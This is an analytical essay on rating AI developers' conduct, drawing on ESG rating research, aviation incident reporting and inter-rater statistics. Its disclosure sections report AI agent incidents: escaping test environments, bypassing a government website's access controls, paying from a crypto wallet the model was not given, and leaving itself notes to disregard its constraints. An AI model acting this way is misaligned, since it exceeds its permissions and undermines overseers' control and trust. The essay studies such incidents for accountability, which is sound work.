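Equal effort still won't produce equal evidence. Ten hours of searching may turn up chat logs and internal emails in American court records, but only company announcements in a country with a controlled press. Suomela says that controversies in general may more often go unnoticed or be suppressed where the press is less free, so their numbers aren't comparable across countries.

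The rater can fill part of this gap by testing the products. Two researchers could hold the same set of conversations about suicide, fraud and medical advice with all nine developers' chatbots, in several languages, and save the results. Anyone can repeat the test, so a serious fault would count as "documented" under the evidence grades even if no newspaper had written about it. Testing a secretive company takes no more work than testing a famous one, though the tests can't show how managers treated a warning.

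### When there is too little evidence for a score

Even after a careful search, some clean records will be very weak evidence of good conduct. In those cases, the rater should print "insufficient evidence" instead of a conduct score.

The mark needs a written rule, or reviewers will use it for companies they distrust and withhold it from companies they like. One workable rule asks four questions:

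- Can journalists in the developer's home country publish criticism of it?
- Can people who suffer harm sue the developer in a court whose filings the public can read?
- Does the developer publish its own incidents, or answer the rater's questions about them?
- Can outside researchers test its current models and publish what they find?

A developer with no cases gets a 10 only if at least three answers are yes. If two or fewer are yes, it gets the mark and no headline score, though the rater still publishes its policy score. The threshold of three is a judgement, and a stricter rater could require all four.

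If the developer does have cases, the rater shouldn't discard them. If a rival of Developer A has one documented case that scores 4, and only two answers are yes, its conduct score should read "at most 4", because more evidence could lower the score but wouldn't remove the known case.

Developers might prefer a mark of "insufficient evidence" to a bad score. A company with no cases could refuse all questions and block outside testing in the hope of never being scored. The rater can make this less attractive by publishing which answers were no and why. Customers can do more to discourage it. For example, a public agency that buys chatbots for schools could treat the mark as a reason not to buy, just as a bank doesn't lend to a business that won't show its accounts.

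Chinese developers would receive the mark more often, and they could fairly object that they don't control their country's courts or newspapers. They do control the other two answers, but a Chinese developer that answered the rater's questions and allowed outside tests would still lack the third. In place of the missing answer, I would accept a report by an independent auditor with access to the company's incident records. Without this option, the rule would penalize a company for where it is based, which is the fault that Barkemeyer and colleagues found in ESG data.

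### The penalty for publishing failures

The second bias makes developers look worse for describing their own failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows how strong it can be. METR had an AI agent search public documents for incidents and kept the 24 with enough detail. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depend on what each company disclosed, so they don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other developers' agents never misbehave.

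Incident databases can add to the effect. *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor, is based on coverage of Anthropic's own risk report. The report described recent internal cyber incidents and a model the company had decided not to release because of its risks. The monitor would not have had this entry if Anthropic had not published the report.

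OpenAI now has the longest published list. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October, most of them from May or June. In one of the latest four, which OpenAI called critical, an internal model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and made a payment from it.

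A rater shouldn't open 19 cases, because the intake rule groups incidents with the same cause and several of these look alike. Others are closer to research findings than incidents. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes a model that left itself notes during training to disregard its usual constraints. OpenAI found 27 examples. That is worrying, and researchers should study it, but nobody suffered harm and the published account doesn't describe a specific near-accident. If raters deducted points for such observations, developers would learn to stop making them.

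The list isn't complete either. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company can leave incidents out. It announced the framework after outsiders exposed an incident it hadn't disclosed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, starting in mid-May. Reuters reported that the company had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI said it hadn't disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared".

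That explanation may be sincere, but it also shows why a developer shouldn't decide alone what is worth disclosing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover these events, and he wants lawmakers to extend them. Until they do, a rater depends on developers' willingness to report, which the rater can influence to some extent.

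First reports can also be too mild. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes how both companies later gave fuller accounts of incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments. A rater should therefore keep self-reported cases open to revision. It shouldn't count a correction as a new incident, because that would give developers a reason not to correct their first reports.

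### How aviation protects people who report

Aviation regulators faced the same problem. Pilots knew about many near misses that nobody else had seen, and they had good reason to keep quiet. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

Unlike NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration can fine a pilot or suspend a licence. But its own regulations bar it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the system doesn't protect. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database.

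Reporting also gives pilots some protection if the Federal Aviation Administration learns of a violation in another way. The agency waives the penalty if the pilot filed a report within ten days, the violation wasn't deliberate, it involved no crime or accident, and the agency hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It may still record the violation.

NASA warns that its database can't show how common a problem is, because people choose whether to report. The same limit applies to METR's list and OpenAI's page.

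A rater of AI developers can't offer the same anonymity. With nine companies, a description of the model and the task would often identify the developer, and a public score has to name the company. A separate body could still run a confidential channel and publish only the technical lessons, as NASA does. In a small precedent, companies that took part in a METR assessment in early 2026 shared two incidents anonymously. The rater shouldn't run this channel itself, because developers would be unlikely to confide in the organisation that grades them.

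The waiver is easier to copy. It keeps the event on the record, requires a quick report, and excludes people who broke the rules deliberately or repeatedly.

### Scoring the incident and its disclosure separately

As suggested in the section on severity, a near miss could be lowered by one level if the developer discloses it within 15 days. Developer A's escaped agent would then score 6 instead of 4. But this discount is probably too small. If Developer A has no other cases, it loses four points for certain by reporting the incident, or six points if it stays silent and someone finds out. A developer that cared only about its score would therefore stay silent unless it thought the chance of exposure was above two in three.

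A full waiver changes the calculation. Reporting then costs nothing, and silence is worse whenever there is any chance of exposure. The discount should be replaced by the following rule:

1. Severity and the company's role depend only on what happened. They are the same whether the developer, a journalist or a victim reported it first.
2. A near miss takes no points off for 90 days if it hurt nobody and the developer published it within 15 days of discovering it, with enough detail for the rater to score it. The case and its severity stay visible.
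3. If the developer proves within those 90 days that it has repaired the cause, the points never apply. If it doesn't, the case counts in full until it does.
4. The waiver doesn't cover a failure that has happened before, or one that managers had been warned about.
5. Every case also gets a disclosure mark, which the rater publishes beside the conduct score and never adds to it.

The last point prevents a developer's openness from offsetting harm in its conduct score. A developer that published an excellent report on a death its chatbot had contributed to would get the best disclosure mark, but the same conduct score as a developer that had said nothing about a similar death.

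| Disclosure mark | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The developer reported first, within 15 days of discovering the incident | An OpenAI model that tried to file fraudulent reports on 6 October, which OpenAI had published by 16 October |
| Late | The developer reported first, but took longer | The Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to the government at least 29 days after documenting it |
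| Exposed | Outsiders found the incident before the developer did | DeepSeek's open database |
| Withheld | The developer knew and kept quiet until outsiders reported it | The German wiki |

The label "withheld" shouldn't raise the severity by itself, because the developer may have had no duty to publish. If the developer lied about the incident or destroyed evidence, MSCI's rule on cover-ups raises the severity by one level.

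Under the waiver, if Developer A had published the agent's escape a week after discovering it, the case would be on record as moderate but would take nothing off the score. Developer A would have 90 days to let an outsider test the tighter limits it promised to put on its agents. If it refused, the case would score 4 on the 91st day, as it does now.

For three months, however, the score would ignore near misses that developers report promptly, and readers who look only at the headline score would not learn of them. I think the waiver is still worthwhile, because most of these incidents happen inside companies and, realistically, the score would never include them otherwise. Some companies will still prefer to stay silent, because the waiver can't stop newspapers from writing about a rogue agent.

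A developer might try to exploit the rule by publishing dozens of trivial near misses to look honest. This would gain it little, because the rater marks each case separately and doesn't add up the marks. A developer might also delay "discovering" an incident until it was ready to publish. The rater should therefore record two delays, from the event to its discovery and from the discovery to publication. The unauthorised cryptocurrency payment took place on 26 June, and OpenAI discovered it in September, at least 67 days later. That delay is a weakness in monitoring, even if the company then reported the payment quickly.

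How much weight a rater can give an empty incident list also depends on the developer's monitoring. Forlini reports that OpenAI says it has extended its checks for misbehaviour to all evaluations and all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The rater should ask every developer what share of its agents' activity it monitors, in testing and in use. If a developer has published no agent incidents and can't show that it looks for them, the rater should mark its record on agents "insufficient evidence", however free the press is in its home country.

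## Testing whether a conduct score measures conduct

Developer A's conduct score of 0.5 out of 10 follows from written rules, but those rules could still produce a score that has little to do with the company's behavior. Three checks can expose this. People who apply the rules separately to the same evidence should reach nearly the same score. Companies with bad scores should later have more or worse incidents, and the conduct score should predict these better than the policy score does. Small changes in method, such as whether an extra case lowers the score by half a point or a whole one, shouldn't change the result much. Researchers have tried versions of these checks on ESG ratings, with results that range from mixed to poor.

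### How much ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six providers' 2014 ESG ratings of 924 companies. The providers included MSCI, Sustainalytics and Refinitiv. The correlation between two providers' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99. Other providers rated some companies in Sustainalytics's top tenth below average.

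The researchers sorted the providers' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and product safety, and estimated how much weight each provider gave each category. This let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG | Equivalent for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by lawsuits | Two teams rate the same death as moderate and severe |
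| Scope | 38% | One rater covers lobbying, another doesn't | One team opens a case for an escaped agent, the other doesn't |
| Weight | 6% | Raters disagree on how much lobbying should count | Two raters deduct different amounts for an extra case |

In an alternative calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little. Weight may matter more in a conduct score. An ESG rating blends dozens of categories, so changing one weight moves it only slightly, but a score that depends on the worst case can move a lot when the rule for combining its parts changes.

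Raters disagreed even about facts anyone can look up. Their data on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people correlated at only 0.59. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect": a company that did well in one category tended to do well in the same rater's other categories. The effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies instead of topics, so a good overall impression of a company raises its score in every category. A rater who assigned one analyst to each AI developer would risk the same bias.

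Controversy scores from different providers don't agree well either. According to the asset manager Aviva Investors (2021), MSCI gave its worst score to 28 of 6,969 companies and ISS gave its worst to 107 of 3,820, but only seven companies were flagged in both datasets. If those seven had the worst score from both, the overlap is well above the one or so expected by chance, but ISS still left three quarters of MSCI's worst-scoring companies out of its own worst group. Aviva Investors attributes the difference to the two firms measuring different things.

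ESG raters could agree more by using the same method, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ratings because it would fix in place an imperfect measure that companies can manipulate. Agreement also doesn't show that ratings are accurate, since two teams that read the same newspapers can agree perfectly and both miss the same incident.

### Do better-rated companies have fewer controversies?

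Several studies, including Suomela's, have found that better-rated companies have more controversies. Suomela's result held after allowing for company size, industry, country and year, and it was strongest for scores on social matters. Kaustia and Zhang had found the same pattern in 2023 with data from the same provider, Refinitiv. *Managing corporate controversies*, by the asset manager Schroders, also found that better-rated companies were slightly more likely to have controversies.

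Bams and van der Kroft provide the most detailed evidence. Using data on 7,232 companies from 2003 to 2020, they divided 169 of Refinitiv's measures into promises (reports, policies, activities and targets) and results (controversies and measured performance). Compared with the market, a portfolio of the best-rated 10% of companies in each industry had 217% more controversies, 77% worse labour conditions and 40% higher emissions. The emissions figure is useful because it is less easily explained by press attention than the controversies are.

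Greater visibility probably accounts for part of the reversed sign. Suomela also suggests that managers opportunistically inflate their scores to get the benefits of a high rating. Complexity may matter too. *Complex Firms, Controversial Outcomes* (Tunyi, Uyar and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,949 listed companies in 37 countries and finds more controversies at those with more complex businesses. Such companies can probably also afford more staff to write policies, so complexity could raise both their scores and their controversy counts without either causing the other. The link between complexity and controversies is stronger at companies followed by more financial analysts. Tunyi and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts fail to restrain complex companies, but analysts may also expose more of these companies' problems.

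Scandals may also lead to high scores, rather than the reverse. Yun, in *The impact of ESG disasters on Green and Brown firms*, expects companies with good ESG reputations to invest in ESG practices after an incident to rebuild those reputations. If so, a high score that comes before one scandal may be the result of an earlier one.

Serafeim (2020), by contrast, found that the consensus of several ratings does predict future ESG news, though less well for companies on which the raters disagree. According to Kellogg Insight (2021), the consensus was an average of ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters. Averaging removes some of the noise in each rating. MSCI and Sustainalytics also lower their main ratings for controversies, so the consensus may predict future news partly because it already includes companies' conduct records. LSEG's core score, the successor to the Refinitiv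 score in Suomela's study, leaves controversies out.

That explanation would fit Glossner's finding that past incidents predict new ones. Glossner suggests in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that an incident measure could predict future incidents better than conventional ratings do. This is encouraging for a conduct score, but the suggestion still needs to be tested by comparing the two measures on the same companies.

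Another approach is to choose the weights that best predict controversies. *Must social performance ratings be idiosyncratic?* describes machine-learning models that predicted controversies well and learned which social indicators matter from how much each contributed to the predictions. A rater can't do this with only nine AI developers. Even with more developers, the model might mostly learn which companies journalists write about.

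### What investors lose and what other people suffer

Much of the research on controversies is about money. In *Determinants and consequences of environmental, social and governance controversies*, Bel-Oms reviewed 43 articles published between 2018 and 2024. They study consequences such as changes in market value, borrowing costs, credit ratings and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Their findings conflict on whether controversies are associated with better or worse company performance. Ten of the articles concern finance and banking, and only two examine environmental, social and governance controversies separately.

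Bel-Oms searched for English-language articles that used the phrases "ESG controversies" or "CSR controversies", so the review could miss studies that use the word "incidents" instead, as Glossner's does. The review also excluded 20 articles whose results didn't concern corporate governance.

Newer work with more data finds a clear financial effect. Brighi, Della Bina and Venturelli (2025), in *Firm value and risk*, studied 10,212 companies in 42 countries and found that controversies lowered market value and raised risk. Good ESG scores reduced the effect on risk, but only when the controversies were of low or moderate severity. If the documents behind a good ESG score can reassure investors after an incident, the fall in a company's share price partly reflects those documents.

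Share prices also react differently to bad ESG news depending on a company's size, so a larger fall does not necessarily mean that the company did more harm. Suomela cites a study by Cui and Docherty in which the shares of small American companies fell by about 2% in the 21 days around such news, while those of the largest fell by 0.5%.

MSCI's own research has the same limit. *The Return and Risk Characteristics of Controversy-Driven Exclusions* (Shah, Nagy and Giese, 2025) tested how investors would have fared if they had excluded companies with bad controversy scores. All three authors work for MSCI, which sells both the scores and indices that use them. They built hypothetical portfolios from a global index of about 8,700 companies, covering January 2015 to December 2024.

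| Scores excluded | Companies excluded, on average | Share of the index's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 311 | 23% | Slightly higher returns than the index, but lower when only social controversies counted |
| 0–4 | 1,205 | 55% | Worse risk-adjusted returns than the index, except when only environmental controversies counted |

The companies and shares in the table are for all types of controversy combined. Fewer than 4% of companies had a score of 0 or 1, but they made up almost a quarter of the index's value. Excluding them therefore tilted the portfolio towards smaller companies in a decade when large ones did better. Excluding companies with severe social controversies also removed Apple, Amazon and Meta, whose stocks rose strongly. The money an investor lost by excluding Meta doesn't show whether Meta deserved its score.

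Shah and colleagues also studied earnings after the 598 occasions between December 2016 and December 2021 when a company lost its green flag. Over the next three years, these companies' earnings per share typically grew more slowly than other companies', except after environmental controversies. The monthly medians for the companies that lost a flag ranged from –37% to +37%, so losing one was a poor predictor of any one company's earnings growth. The study didn't test whether these companies went on to hurt more people.

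Researchers could test whether controversy scores measure conduct by comparing them with records that don't come from the news, such as workplace injuries, pollution measurements or regulators' lists of violations. Raghunandan and Rajgopal used official violations to check ESG scores, but not controversy scores. News coverage could miss much of the harm. Aviva Investors cites a figure of 7,500 deaths a day from poor working conditions and points out that not all of them make headlines.

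### Do companies behave better after a bad score?

The evidence is mostly indirect. Bams and van der Kroft studied a European Union directive that made companies report more about ESG matters without requiring them to perform better. They compared companies in Germany and Austria, where the directive applied, with similar ones in Switzerland, where it didn't. The directive inflated ESG ratings, which reduced the companies' cost of capital by about 0.9 percentage points. Companies therefore have a financial reason to seek higher ratings, and they can get them by reporting more without performing better.

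*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia) found that when Sustainalytics changed the weights of its criteria, companies' raw scores tended to rise on the criteria that had gained weight. The paper found little evidence that these gains predicted how companies handled toxic chemicals over the next two years, and RepRisk incident data also cast doubt on any real change in behaviour. Sustainalytics may have changed how it measured the criteria at the same time, but that alone wouldn't explain why the scores rose.

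Disagreement between raters further weakens the incentive to improve, because a company can't tell which improvements will count. The incentive is also weaker when a score doesn't reflect a company's reforms. In 2021, six years after the emissions scandal, Volkswagen still had a 0 from MSCI despite major organisational changes. Aviva Investors also compares Airbus, which admitted bribery and replaced its chief executive and finance chief, with Boeing, which kept largely the same management after two fatal crashes of its 737 MAX. The two companies had similarly low scores in Aviva's system, which relies partly on MSCI's indicators.

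A rater of AI developers can look for signs that its scores lead to repairs by recording when each developer received the draft of a case, when the rater published it and when the developer repaired the cause. Suppose a fault has been public for eight months and Developer A fixes it a week after receiving the draft. Several such cases would be decent evidence that the scores caused the repairs, though one wouldn't prove it.

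If a bad score leads a company to make repairs, the company will then have fewer incidents than the score implied, and the score may look like a bad forecast. The rater needs the repair dates to distinguish this case from one in which the score was wrong.

### Two teams score the same cases

The simplest check on an AI conduct score is to have two teams apply the rules separately.

1. An editor gives both teams the same reports and original evidence, with the developer's name removed where possible. The reports are in random order, so that nobody judges one company's cases in a row.
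2. Each team decides which reports qualify as cases, then grades the evidence and rates the severity and the company's role. Neither team sees the other's results.
3. The rater counts the disagreements at each step before anyone discusses them.
4. The teams settle each dispute and rewrite any rule that caused more than one.

People will recognize the Grok images case even with the names removed, but removing names may help with less famous cases. Both teams should also run their own searches once a year, because using a shared set of reports hides any disagreement about what to look for.

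Counting how often the teams agree isn't enough. If nearly every case is minor, two teams that label everything "minor" will agree almost all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Berg and colleagues used, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers prefer values above 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The six ESG raters reached 0.55.

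Suppose the teams judge whether each of ten cases is at least severe. This threshold matters most because a company loses three points when a case reaches it.

| | Team 2: severe or worse | Team 2: less than severe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team 1: severe or worse** | 2 | 1 |
| **Team 1: less than severe** | 1 | 6 |

The two graders disagree on two cases out of ten, so the observed disagreement is 0.20. Together they gave 20 verdicts, of which 6 were "severe or worse" and 14 were not. The chance that two of these verdicts drawn at random would differ is 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or 0.44. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 ÷ 0.44, or about 0.55. Although the graders agree on 80% of cases, their agreement is no better than that among the ESG raters.

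Ten cases are too few to show whether the rules are reliable, though. One fewer dispute would raise alpha to a passing value of at least 0.75, and one more would lower it to 0.37 or lower. The rater should publish the disputed cases and both teams' reasons along with alpha, since readers will learn more from them than from alpha alone.

### Checking a frozen score against the next year

To test whether the scores predict later conduct, the rater should publish every developer's conduct score and policy score on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2027, and keep an unaltered copy. A year later, people who haven't seen the scores should collect only cases of failures that happened after that date and score them with the same formula. Otherwise, a new article about an old scandal would make the conduct score seem to have predicted something that had already happened.

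Nine developers form 36 pairs. The rater counts the pairs in which the developer with the worse conduct score also had the worse year, then repeats the count using the policy scores. A third count should use the number of news articles about each developer before the fixed date. If article counts predict new cases as well as the conduct score does, the score may be measuring how well known a developer is.

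I would also repeat the test with an outcome that doesn't depend on the press, such as the faults researchers find when they ask all nine chatbots the same questions. A conduct score that predicted those faults would be much more convincing, at least for harms that chatbots cause in conversation.

The conduct score would have to order 28 of the 36 pairs correctly to pass the usual test of statistical significance, assuming no ties. If three developers had "insufficient evidence" instead of a score, it would have to order 14 of the remaining 15 pairs correctly. If the conduct score ordered 25 pairs correctly and the policy score ordered 20, that wouldn't show that the conduct score predicts better.

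### How far Developer A's score moves

The third check needs no new data. The rater changes one rule at a time and recalculates the headline score. Developer A's policy score stays at 4.0 out of 5 while the cap changes. Unless the table gives another rule, the headline score is the lower of the two.

| Change | Conduct score (0–10) | Headline score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Decay** | | |
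| Starts when the incident becomes public, as at LSEG | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| Never starts, even after a repair | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| **Role and severity** | | |
| Role in the user's death is indirect | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Death is moderate, as under MSCI's list of vulnerable groups | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Escaped agent counts only for the harm it did | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| **Combining the cases** | | |
| Worst case only | 1.0 | 1.4 |
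| A full point off for each extra case, instead of half | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the three cases | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| **Combining conduct with policy** | | |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The headline score stays well below 4.0 in every version, so the finding that Developer A's conduct is much worse than its documents is fairly robust. The half-point deduction, which looked arbitrary, has little effect. The decay rule has the largest effect, because under LSEG's version the escaped agent replaces the death as the worst case.

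Combining three changes would remove most of Developer A's penalty. With LSEG's decay, MSCI's list of vulnerable groups and no points for potential harm, its conduct score would be 6.3 and its headline score 3.5. Each of these choices has a precedent at a large ESG rater.

A large movement means the original rule needs an especially strong defence, but doesn't make the rule wrong. The decay rule has such a defence, because LSEG's version would reward Developer A for waiting.

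Rankings are more fragile than scores. Suppose a rival has a policy score of 3.0 and one new case that scores 4, which gives it a headline score of 2.6. That is well above Developer A's 1.2, but LSEG's decay rule would raise Developer A to 2.8 and put it ahead. The rater should rerun the whole ranking for each change in the table. If two developers swap places after a minor change, such as a different deduction for an extra case, the rater should list them as tied.

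### What nine developers can't show

Repeating the frozen test for five years would produce 45 yearly results, but they would come from the same nine companies, often with the same managers, so one consistently careless developer could account for most of the pattern. The rater will probably also have changed some rules by then. It should keep calculating scores under the old rules alongside the new ones, because otherwise the test would have to start again with every revision.

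As with the correction for size, nine companies are too few to separate conduct from other causes, such as the number of users or a country's courts.

Whether the score tracks the risk of a catastrophe is the hardest thing to check. If each of the nine developers independently had a 5% chance of causing one next year, there would still be a 63% chance that none happened. A year without a catastrophe therefore can't show that the developers with good scores were safe, or that the rater judged the near misses correctly. For the near misses, the rater can at least ask outside engineers who haven't seen the published score to estimate how many safeguards were left when each event ended.
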